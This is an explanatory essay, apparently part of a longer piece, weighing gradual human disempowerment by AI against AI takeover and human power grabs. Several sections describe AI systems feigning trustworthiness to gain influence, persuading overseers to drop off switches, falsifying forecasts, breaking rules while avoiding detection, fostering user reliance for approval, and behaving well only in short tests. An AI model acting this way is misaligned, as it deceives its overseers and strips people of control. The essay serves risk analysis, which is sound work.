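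In an economic model described in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough that there is always work for people. Wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and automation passes it. The experience of the last two centuries fits both possibilities, because no machine had come near such a limit, so we can learn more from it about the early stages of AI than about the late ones.

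A fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is also less alarming than it may appear, because workers can receive a smaller share and still earn more. If national income grows from 100 to 200 and workers' income from 60 to 100, the labour share falls from 60% to 50% while their income rises by two thirds. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labour share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level at which wages would be highest. By that estimate, technology that lowered the share would raise pay in all twelve.

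That estimate assumes competitive markets, so it wouldn't apply if the labour share fell because powerful companies were overcharging their customers. It is still good evidence that a fall in the labour share doesn't always lead to poverty. It is a weaker response to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about influence. Workers in the invented country could earn twice as much as their parents and still matter little to a government that got twelve times as much tax from AI-run companies.

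### Would people still be in charge as owners and voters?

People who own the machines don't need wages. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares already lives partly on income from capital. People without jobs could also vote to share the proceeds of AI. If the invented country has 20 million adults, the 185 billion crowns from AI-run companies comes to 9,250 crowns a year for each of them, which would give them a strong reason to vote.

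Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could weaken voting and consumer choice too. Voters need to understand roughly what their government is doing and to find candidates who can change it. Shareholders need managers who can overrule the company's AI without ruining the company. They also need the state to enforce their property rights, which it may have little reason to do for millions of small shareholders it no longer needs for anything else. These are reasons to doubt that formal rights would be enough, but they don't show that those rights would become worthless.

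*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI with rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get most of their income from natural resources rather than from their citizens' work. It argues that such governments have less reason to look after their people, and therefore recommends passing taxes on AI early, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

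Norway is a counterexample. As *Resolving the automation paradox* points out, it is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a national fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that resource income does much less damage where people already have firm control of the state. Several Gulf monarchies also provide generous public services while giving their citizens little say in government. A state that doesn't depend on its people may still treat them well, but they then rely on its goodwill.

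The comparison is also too reassuring, because even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and they can refuse or change sides. A state with capable AI might not need them. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last, likewise warns that the conditions that sustained modern democracies may not continue.

The example of owners and voters also raises the question of who would lose power, since a few people who kept control of the AI companies could rule while most of humanity was powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents the idea as most useful for thinking about misalignment and the concentration of power. It reports finding no version so far that at once avoids relying heavily on misalignment, disempowers everyone rather than most people, and is about as plausible as power-seeking AI or a coup by people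 using AI. It allows that a milder misalignment, without power-seeking, might produce something distinct.

This objection is a strong one against the claim that all humans would lose power, because the owners of a very profitable company have every reason to keep a way to control it and can pay for the best advice on how to do so. It gives everyone else little reassurance, since the invented government's workers lose their influence whether the five companies answer to a handful of billionaires or to nobody.

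### Would AI systems protect the people they serve?

A loyal AI adviser could be a powerful defence against gradual disempowerment. It could read every bill before parliament, warn its user about any that would leave her worse off, and put her in touch with a million others in the same position. 80,000 Hours lists a similar hope among the reasons not to worry, which is that advanced systems may help people deal with this danger if they avoid the other dangers of AI.

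Defenders of the argument reply that companies and governments, rather than individuals, would deploy most of the powerful systems. An AI that faithfully serves a bank will advance the bank's interests, which differ from its customers'. Good advice also has limits when the problem is collective. If a clerk's AI correctly warns him that the ministry plans to replace him, he still can't stop the ministry by himself.

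People may not choose AI that protects their independence, either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead author did the research while at Anthropic, and two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the gradual disempowerment paper.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They give the example of someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so they ask an AI to write a comment for a public consultation. If the comment doesn't express their view, they have acted against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a conversation what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential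 for such harm. They also counted signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the researchers found | Conversations per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 76 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 10 and 100 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 10 and 100 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 48 |
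| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 18 |
| Signs that a user's value judgments had become distorted | None |

The rates are low, but people use chatbots a lot. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of that kind. The problems were also concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

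In some conversations, the AI wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with instructions about emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and users kept coming back for the next one. Some people who sent these messages later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs. In other conversations, the AI confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

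Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. This is the study's most useful result for the gradual argument, because it suggests a company that follows its customers' ratings could make its product more disempowering without meaning to. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The researchers don't know why, but it may be because the people who send feedback changed.

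AI models rated the conversations, mostly the company's own Claude Opus 4.5, and over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings. A larger limitation is that the study measured something different from the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe. Poor dating advice doesn't take away someone's job or vote. A society could also lose power without anyone in it holding a false belief, if AI did all the work that mattered. Sharma and colleagues deliberately don't count losing a skill as disempowering when people can still see the world accurately and act on their values, but widespread loss of skills could make it hard to take work back from AI.

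Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If the people in those teams tend to adopt the AI's judgments, and the teams win because they are faster, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that none of those people really hold.

A mathematical model of one person and one AI adviser shows how such reliance might grow. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, supposes that a person follows the AI's advice some of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If ε (epsilon) is the proportion of the time they follow it, then in the next round

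new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the AI's messages encourage reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose someone starts by following 10% of the advice, with η at 0.2 and δ at 0.05. They follow 27.5% after one round, about 41% after two and about 50% after three, and eventually level off at 80%.

Oberman proves that an AI rewarded for approval in each round can earn the most reward by encouraging people to rely on it, if it gives future rewards enough weight. In his worked example, the best strategy never encourages reliance in a session of fifteen rounds but includes encouraging it in a session of sixteen. A short test could therefore make an AI look safe when it would behave differently over a year. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, but doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice.

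The model leaves out people who use advice to think for themselves, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another road. It also describes only one person, so we can't use it to estimate how common such reliance on AI is. But it shows how an AI that only wants approval could end up making most of someone's decisions, which raises the question of whether that should count as seeking power.

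### Could people act together to stop it?

A company or country facing competition can't limit its use of AI alone, but people often solve such problems together. If a law required every accountancy firm to have a human check each tax return, no firm would lose customers by complying. Unions, regulators and treaties exist largely to coordinate people in this way.

Jedlička makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes things worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people notice what is happening to them and organise. In the earlier arithmetic, a loss of 10 points might provoke a protest movement that wins back 8.

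Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI has replaced many workers. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress becomes unpredictable. He doesn't claim the result would be good. Opposition could lead to sensible laws, but also to violent conflict or to some countries banning what others adopt.

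This criticism seems right that the argument needs a better explanation than the slowness of the process for why millions of people would lose their livelihoods and do nothing. But opposition needs a way to succeed, and AI might weaken what protest movements depend on, such as the ability to strike, reach an audience and win over soldiers. International competition makes the problem harder, because a country that protects its accountants' jobs can still lose business to one that doesn't.

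Kulveit and colleagues don't treat this loss of power as inevitable either. According to 80,000 Hours, they propose measuring how much influence people and AI have in the economy, culture and politics, to spot warning signs early. They also suggest requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can still compete. Most of these measures would need political support while people still had the power to insist on them. In the invented country, a general strike would hurt the government most in the first year, when health and education were safe and hardly anyone saw a reason to strike.

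## Does the gradual account really do without power-seeking?

Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose power to AI "without any coordinated power-seeking". This wording does not rule out uncoordinated power-seeking, or AI systems that seek power while companies and governments are replacing people for ordinary reasons. The gradual account and the takeover account may therefore overlap, and one of the best-known essays on AI risk contains both.

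### Christiano's slow decline and what could follow it

Christiano's *What failure looks like* moves from a slow decline to a chain of automated failures that could end in a takeover. The decline starts because machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, and trial and error suits goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that win votes. It can't use the same method to help a voter work out which candidate would make the country better, because nobody could score the answers for years. Christiano therefore expects machine learning to help mainly with measurable goals. Police forces, for example, would get better at reducing reported crime than at reducing crime, and investors would grow richer on paper while their advisers misled them about what the money was achieving.

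People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But the systems would eventually become too complex to correct without more AI, which people would again have to train on something measurable. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

The AI in this part of the essay doesn't have to seek power, but it also isn't doing what people want. Christiano presents the whole essay as a picture of what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that people could lose influence even if every AI did its job as asked.

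Christiano then adds systems that seek influence to his account. Developers train AI by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. A system that wants influence will score well if it understands that good scores lead to wider use. A system that just wants to do the job will also score well, so developers can't tell the two apart by their scores alone. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy may not help, because seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence.

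Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Instrumental convergence suggests that they could be common. But training changes a system a little at a time, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending. The agent in the boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and never tried to please its developers by finishing the race, probably because nothing in its training had taught it that developers existed. This example is less reassuring about language models, which know a great deal about how developers train and test them.

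In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers were taking it to describe a world without robot armies. Christiano agreed that such armies were an important part of the later stage. He thought a takeover would follow soon after things got out of control, perhaps in about a year. In his version, the gradual decline is mostly the period when people could still have prevented a takeover.

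### How competition could select for influence

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that power-seeking could spread among AI systems even if no developer wanted it. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because companies give them different goals and limits, copy the ones that do well, and drop the rest.

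For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI never to get caught breaking it. The AI with the looser rule has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. Suppose 1% of business agents start with the looser rule, and the ratio of these agents to the others rises by 10% with each round of copying. They will make up just over half of all agents after 49 rounds and more than 99% after 100.

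Hendrycks thinks the same competition that would spread power-seeking AI would also push people to hand decisions over to AI, gradually disempowering them. Safe AI from some developers would not be enough if their customers kept switching to less ethical systems.

But selection can just as easily work against agents with the looser rule. If fines made them grow 5% more slowly than other agents, their share would fall from 1% to less than 0.1% after 49 rounds. Similarly, a city that takes unsafe taxis off the road will end up with mostly safe ones, even though maintenance costs money. Jedlička objects that gradual accounts treat technology as if it developed by its own logic. In an image Jedlička borrows from the historian Alex Roland, technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

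Kulveit and colleagues cite a less comforting view from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition can constrain the overall result even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. No government can inspect every AI in the world the way the city can inspect every taxi on its streets. Hendrycks's argument is therefore most convincing where nobody can enforce a common rule on the competitors, as with rival armies.

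### Critch's processes that nobody controls

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks looking for a culprit can be a mistake. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments under the name tkgilbert, says roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the behaviour of particular companies.

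Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies buy software that is meant to help their managers but ends up replacing them. Highly automated companies make deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another, until together they can meet all their own needs. People get cheap goods and the former workers get generous retirement packages, which makes it hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

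Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of falling behind. Competition keeps the ending the same. If one company slows down, others take its business, and the economy as a whole goes on automating. Kulveit and colleagues quote his personal estimate, from 2024, of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

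The story still involves some power-seeking. Critch describes the factories as "well-defended". If AI systems defend them against the wishes of the people they are supposed to serve, those systems are acting to keep power. The defenders could also be human. In the version with the banks, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them.

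### Does it count if nobody intends it?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the word "selfish" for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends to. An AI that automates a task and leaves many people without work has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it doesn't know what a human is. By this definition, gradual disempowerment involves a great deal of selfish AI. But calling all of it power-seeking would be confusing, because it would put an AI that managers promote for good work in the same class as one that breaks into their computers.

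A better test is whether a system changes its behaviour to gain or keep power. A hospital's scheduling AI might also end up in charge of staffing and purchasing because managers find it useful. If they take purchasing back and it carries on with its other work, it gained power without seeking it. It would be seeking power if it responded by sending them drug shortage forecasts that it knew were false.

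An institution can meet this test even if no AI inside it does. A company may lobby against a new tax because lobbying is somebody's job, and the AI that drafts the letters may have no interest in whether they work. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI-run states become self-serving and start "optimizing for their own persistence and power". Their account therefore does not require AI systems that seek power, but its worst outcomes may still involve institutions that seek it.

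This distinction affects where people should look for trouble. Developers can test a model for power-seeking and change its training. If only the institution seeks power, every model in it could pass those tests, and an inspector would learn more by asking who can overrule the institution and what happens to them when they try. Critch recommends changing both models and institutions, by giving AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people and reducing the competitive pressure on companies. Someone who defined power-seeking to include the institutional kind could also give Carlsmith's fourth premise a higher probability without expecting anything different to happen.

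### Could dependence leave society open to a takeover?

Gradual dependence could make a later takeover easier. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state unless people manage it carefully. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's goals.

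Even a small yearly chance of such a trigger would add up if society stayed vulnerable for decades. Stix and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not estimate how likely any particular disaster is. They recommend keeping this vulnerability from leading to disaster by limiting AI systems' permissions, monitoring them closely and preparing for emergencies.

Some of this dependence already exists inside AI companies. Bengio and colleagues report in the *Singapore Consensus* that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so their staff may struggle to check that oversight.

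AI systems that already had a lot of authority might have less reason to attempt a takeover. Responding to Christiano's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He noted that all the world's leaders could launch coups at the same moment, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that something similar did happen in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. He added that AI systems might hold back because they expected to gain control anyway, which he thought would be almost as bad.

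### Could misaligned systems speed up the slide within the law?

An AI can gain influence without using force. Christiano suggests that influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that more people would consult them. He allows that they might even end up in control legally. Hendrycks imagines AI systems persuading their overseers that an off switch is an unnecessary risk to reliability.

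Suppose a finance ministry asks its AI adviser where to save money, and the adviser, seeking power, recommends automating the office that audits AI systems. An honest adviser might recommend the same thing, because the office is expensive and the software is good. Every step would be legal and have a minister's approval. A historian might be unable to tell whether the country handed over its government because AI was cheaper or because the AI had steered it into doing so.

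The ministry could test the adviser by giving it many pairs of plans that cost the same, where one plan leaves officials with more control. An adviser with no interest in influence should not consistently prefer the plan that leaves them with less. Without tests like this, a peaceful handover is poor evidence that no AI sought power. This weakens any claim that the two accounts describe separate dangers, because misaligned AI could hide most easily in a society that was already willingly handing over its decisions.

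### Could people use AI to seize power for themselves?

People, as well as misaligned AI, could exploit this dependence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could help a small group seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to find, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

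This route depends on obedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI officials, if people succeed in controlling them, would not build up their own power or challenge orders out of personal conviction. They would therefore appeal both to an honest government that wants less corruption and to a president who wants to ignore an election.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information reaches people. This danger doesn't require a coup, since a company whose assistant answered most of a country's questions could use it to influence an election.

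LeCun is right that people with familiar motives could misuse AI well before any AI wanted to rule. But that danger doesn't make an AI takeover less likely. Someone planning a coup would have to trust AI with the means to carry it out, and would have few people left to oversee it. The AI could then keep power for itself, turning the coup into an AI takeover, though if it handed over power as instructed, that would be good evidence that it was loyal to its user.

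Remedies for the two dangers can also conflict. Giving many companies and countries their own powerful AI would make it harder for any one of them to control everyone's information, but it would increase the competition that worries Critch and Hendrycks.

### Would solving alignment stop the gradual route?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. A company's board might meet its AI chief executive every week to discuss whether the AI's decisions are good for people. Rival companies drop these meetings and act faster. The company starts to lose business, so the board tells the AI to stop consulting it, and the AI obeys. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would lose business to its rivals.

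The opposing case is that a well-aligned AI would warn the board that the company's owners were on course to lose everything. Other companies' AI systems would give the same warning and could help draft a rule bringing the meetings back everywhere. Governments' own advisers would tell them that they too would lose power, and only a few powerful governments would have to agree. Shulman expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse much of the earlier damage.

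Looking after people might also cost too little to make a company uncompetitive. Suppose one company reinvests all its income, another spends 5% of its income on people, and growth is proportional to the share reinvested. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the other has grown about 700-fold and is still a serious competitor. If it had spent half its income on people, it would have grown only about 32-fold. This argument depends on people staying cheap to support. Kulveit and colleagues warn that supporting them could become expensive, because AI systems could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. Slow human decisions could also cost a company far more than wages or pensions.

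Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If an AI keeps its board happy from week to week while leading it towards a result the board would hate, one person could call the AI aligned because it follows instructions, and another misaligned because it fails to serve the board's real interests. Alignment in the second sense would probably prevent the gradual disempowerment of people who had powerful AI working for them. It would do much less to protect people who encountered powerful AI only through a landlord or a tax office.

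Solving alignment would still make gradual disempowerment easier to stop, because people would have less reason to fear that a seemingly harmless AI adviser was gathering influence. But Stix and colleagues point out that AI could still malfunction, and that obedient AI could make it easier for people to seize power.

### What each route needs

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and having no fixed level of competence. The table applies similar questions to four routes and lists the minimum requirements for each.

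| Route | Misaligned goals? | Power-seeking by AI? | Superhuman ability? | Cooperation among AIs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes, unless a person orders it | Yes | Probably, in skills such as hacking or strategy | Only if no single system is powerful enough |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disputed | No, though it could speed things up | No, but AI must be cheaper or better than people at most important work | No secret cooperation, only ordinary trade and shared work |
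| Human seizure of power with AI | No | No, because people seek the power | Not necessarily, if AI can replace enough soldiers and officials | Only as much as the people in charge order |
| Accident or misuse | No | No | No, though greater ability could increase the harm | No, though connected systems could spread a failure |

The answer to whether an AI would need superhuman ability to take over is the one most likely to change as society changes. An AI might need much less skill if gradual disempowerment had already put AI in charge of the army and the banks, or if a dictator had done so to stay in power.

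## Would losing power be a catastrophe?

Whether people lose power suddenly or gradually, the argument also depends on the claim that the loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was 95% confident that a permanent, unintended loss of power to AI would be one. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a gradual erosion of human influence could lead to one. Calling the loss a catastrophe is partly a judgment about what makes a future good.

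### Three things disempowerment can mean

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates three ways in which an AI takeover could disempower people.

Being dominated means being under someone's illegitimate power, and not all power over others is illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their good. A coach who threatened to end his players' careers unless they did his gardening would dominate them.

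Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. A mining company that drains a family's only well incapacitates them in this sense, even if nobody at the company has given them an order.

Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. A human dictator who ruled the world would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be making the decisions. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation.

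A takeover could bring any of these without the others:

| Outcome | Domination? | Incapacitation? | Disenfranchisement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems force people to work for them | Yes | Probably | Only if they also shape civilisation as a whole |
| AI systems take the farmland and power stations and ignore people | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems rule the world but look after everyone | Disputed | No | Yes |
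| People keep and can defend Earth, and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy | No | No | Yes, over nearly everything |

An AI could also become much more powerful without any of this happening. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, while her patients gain years in which to do things of their own. Instrumental convergence is about this kind of power, the ability to get things done, which one party can gain without another losing it. Bales therefore thinks it is a mistake to argue directly from AI gaining power to people losing it. He considers two possible links: AI systems might want to control people, or they might take resources that people need.

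Controlling people would help an AI only if it benefited from their work or feared their interference. A weak system couldn't control them, and a very strong one might not need their work or have anything to fear from them. Bales calls the range of capability in between the Goldilocks zone, and he leaves open whether it exists. A system might also grow too strong for the zone, so that it oppressed people for a while and then left them alone. Even within the zone, force may not be the best method. Countries often trade with their neighbours instead of invading them, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. An AI that hired people would also give them less reason to try to shut it down.

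Bales thinks the most radical outcomes are most plausible if AI systems have goals that cover long periods and huge scales, but he considers the existing arguments that they will have such goals speculative.

He mostly sets aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, but his distinctions help show why some would not be existential catastrophes. Thirty years of domination or incapacitation would be terrible, but humanity could recover. Disenfranchisement could last forever and still leave everyone on Earth free and comfortable. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment. Few people would dispute that extinction is a catastrophe, but an argument that relies on that example doesn't cover the milder cases.

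### Why expect the future to go badly?

Whether a loss of power is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value the future loses, so Carlsmith's last premise is largely about what AI systems would do once in charge. If flawed goals had led them to seize power, it would be surprising for those same goals to lead them to build a good world.

Carlsmith disagrees with the optimistic view that any sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and do it. He argues that a more intelligent version of an AI programmed to lose at chess would only be better at losing. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents have strategic reasons to cooperate, but notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. A system far stronger than people would also have less to fear from treating them badly.

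Losing power could be a catastrophe even if AI systems are not cruel, because people without influence depend on the goodwill of whoever has it, and that goodwill may not last. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that the AI systems in charge stopped looking after people, and people could never recover from this, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63%. The yearly risk might fall as the systems became more stable. People who govern themselves also run risks, such as nuclear war, but they can at least respond when something starts to go wrong. Bales argues that disenfranchisement would also remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who want humanity to survive now make many important decisions.

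AI systems that were indifferent to people could still harm them if both needed the same things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people but have another use for their atoms. The harm could also come through ordinary markets. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a gradual scenario in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic survival needs.

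This could happen even to someone whose income was rising. Suppose a woman earns 50,000 crowns a year and spends 20,000 on necessities, half of which pays for the land and energy needed to produce them. Her income grows by 3% a year, but AI companies bid up the price of land and energy by 10% a year. After 23 years she earns almost twice as much, but her necessities cost more than her whole income.

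Human needs would not necessarily lose such a contest. If the woman owned enough land to live on, the same rise in prices would make her richer, provided someone still enforced her property rights. AI systems with modest goals would need only modest resources, although Bales warns that a great many of them could together strip an area like locusts. Once AI systems could expand into space, even a slight concern for people might be enough to protect them, because sparing Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But the systems would start on Earth, where the nearest resources are the ones people use.

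### Could people live well without power?

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Some people have found this idea attractive. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be the family pet.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that losing power to AI would be a disaster even if the AI were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. A dog that is free to roam the house is still dominated in this sense, because its owner could confine it at any time.

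Sparrow thinks a superintelligent AI would be people's master even if it asked for their opinions and acted on them, because they could not remove it. Governments also interfere in people's lives, but citizens of a democracy can challenge their government's decisions and eventually vote it out. Sparrow expects people to spend a lot of effort trying to please the AI, as employees do with an unpredictable boss. Giving the AI a permanent desire to serve people might not help, because its idea of their interests would be fixed and could come to differ from their own.

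Luck replies by applying the same reasoning to God. A perfectly good God could still interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power. If people should not want a friendly superintelligence because it would dominate them, it seems they should not want God to exist either. So anyone who hopes God exists has to reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

For people who share that hope, the comparison suggests that a greater good can outweigh freedom from domination. It is a weaker argument for an AI ruler, because many believers regard goodness as part of God's nature, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on how well fallible people had trained it.

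Welfare and self-government are different goods. A woman in a care home may have good food, good company and a garden while her nephew controls her money and decides who can visit. A poor farmer may run his own life and have a vote but sometimes go hungry. Someone who values only welfare should judge benevolent AI rule by how well people live under it, and for the very poor it might be a great improvement. Someone who also values self-government should see a loss even if nobody is unhappy.

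If people were treated well and this lasted, the first person would therefore see no catastrophe, but the second would still see one of a different kind. It seems hard to call that loss of power as bad as extinction, since most people in history had little say in how their societies were run, and many still had lives worth living. It is harder to judge whether the good treatment would last.

People who care about the very long term may also object to a future in which humanity flourishes but stays small. If the value of a future grows in proportion to its resources, keeping one of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars preserves hardly any of what humanity could have achieved, but people have lost very little if a flourishing Earth is enough. Bales leaves open how much would be lost, and suggests that the answer depends partly on what the AI systems would build with the remaining resources.

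### Could AI successors make up for the loss?

Thorstad mentions, as one way to reject Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous than people. If AI systems can have experiences, a future full of happy ones might contain at least as much good as a human future. Carlsmith loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity", so on his definition the end of human rule would not automatically destroy humanity's potential.

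This hope depends on what the successors would be like. If they felt nothing, a galaxy full of them would contain no happiness, and even if they had feelings, they might use its resources for something worthless. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems might turn out to be conscious or to have partly good goals, but he says people have very little idea how to tell which systems deserve moral concern. That makes it rash to count on successors to make up for a takeover.

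Killing people to make room for AI successors would be wrong even if the successors were wonderful. If the long-term future went well, the event might not be an existential catastrophe, but for the people alive at the time it would be as bad as any catastrophe could be. A takeover by worthy successors would avoid catastrophe altogether only if it were peaceful and people agreed to it.

Bales adds that the order of events matters. If AI systems with moral status already lived among people and greatly outnumbered them, it might be fair for those systems to have more influence, but it does not follow that people should create them. Similarly, a village of 200 could not fairly deny the vote to 1,000 newcomers who had settled there, but before building houses for them, it could reasonably consider how they would affect its elections.

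### Is it a loss if future people never exist?

Much of what humanity could lose lies in future lives. Some philosophers deny that the absence of those lives would be a loss. Thorstad cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child do not harm that child, because the child never exists.

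Accepting this view can greatly lower an estimate of how bad extinction would be. Suppose that without a catastrophe, another 100 billion people would live good lives over the next thousand years. Someone who counts their absence as a loss will think it far outweighs the deaths of the roughly eight billion people alive today, while someone who accepts the view will count only those deaths. But a takeover that killed eight billion people would still be the worst event in history. Someone who accepts the view also has reason to worry about a takeover that people survived, because any children they then had who grew up hungry or afraid would be real people with bad lives.

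The view matters most when judging a slow and peaceful decline. If people lived comfortably under AI rule but each generation was half the size of the one before, humanity would die out after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone having to die early. Someone who sees no loss in future generations never being born might find nothing catastrophic in this. Still, the last few people could be very lonely, and many people alive today care whether humanity continues.

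Thorstad also cites David Benatar for the worry that humanity's descendants might suffer, in which case a future without them might be no worse. This is a poor reason to be relaxed about losing power to AI, because people without influence could do little to make the future less painful, and AI systems might themselves create a great deal of suffering.

### Does consent make a slow loss better?

An AI takeover happens against people's will, so nobody can defend it by saying that people agreed to it. In gradual disempowerment, people might agree to every step. If a town votes to let an AI run its buses, then its schools and finally its budget, and is pleased with the results each time, it is not obvious that anyone has wronged the residents. The AI's power over them could look much like the power of Bales's coach.

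However, people can agree to every step without agreeing to the result. If each of ten votes takes away a fifth of the residents' remaining influence, they end up with about 11% of what they started with. They might think the better services made each vote worth it, yet have refused if asked at the start to give up nearly nine tenths of their influence. Carlsmith wants people to make any decision to share power with AI on purpose, knowing what they are doing and why, and a series of small votes could easily fail that test.

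Competition can also make consent less meaningful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies handing authority to AI to keep up with their rivals, even though nobody wants to surrender it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who opens on Sundays because all his rivals do has chosen to open, but he may wish that none of them had faced the choice.

People may also welcome something at the time and regret it later, as some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues regretted sending messages that an AI had written for them. Children born after the handover would not have agreed to it.

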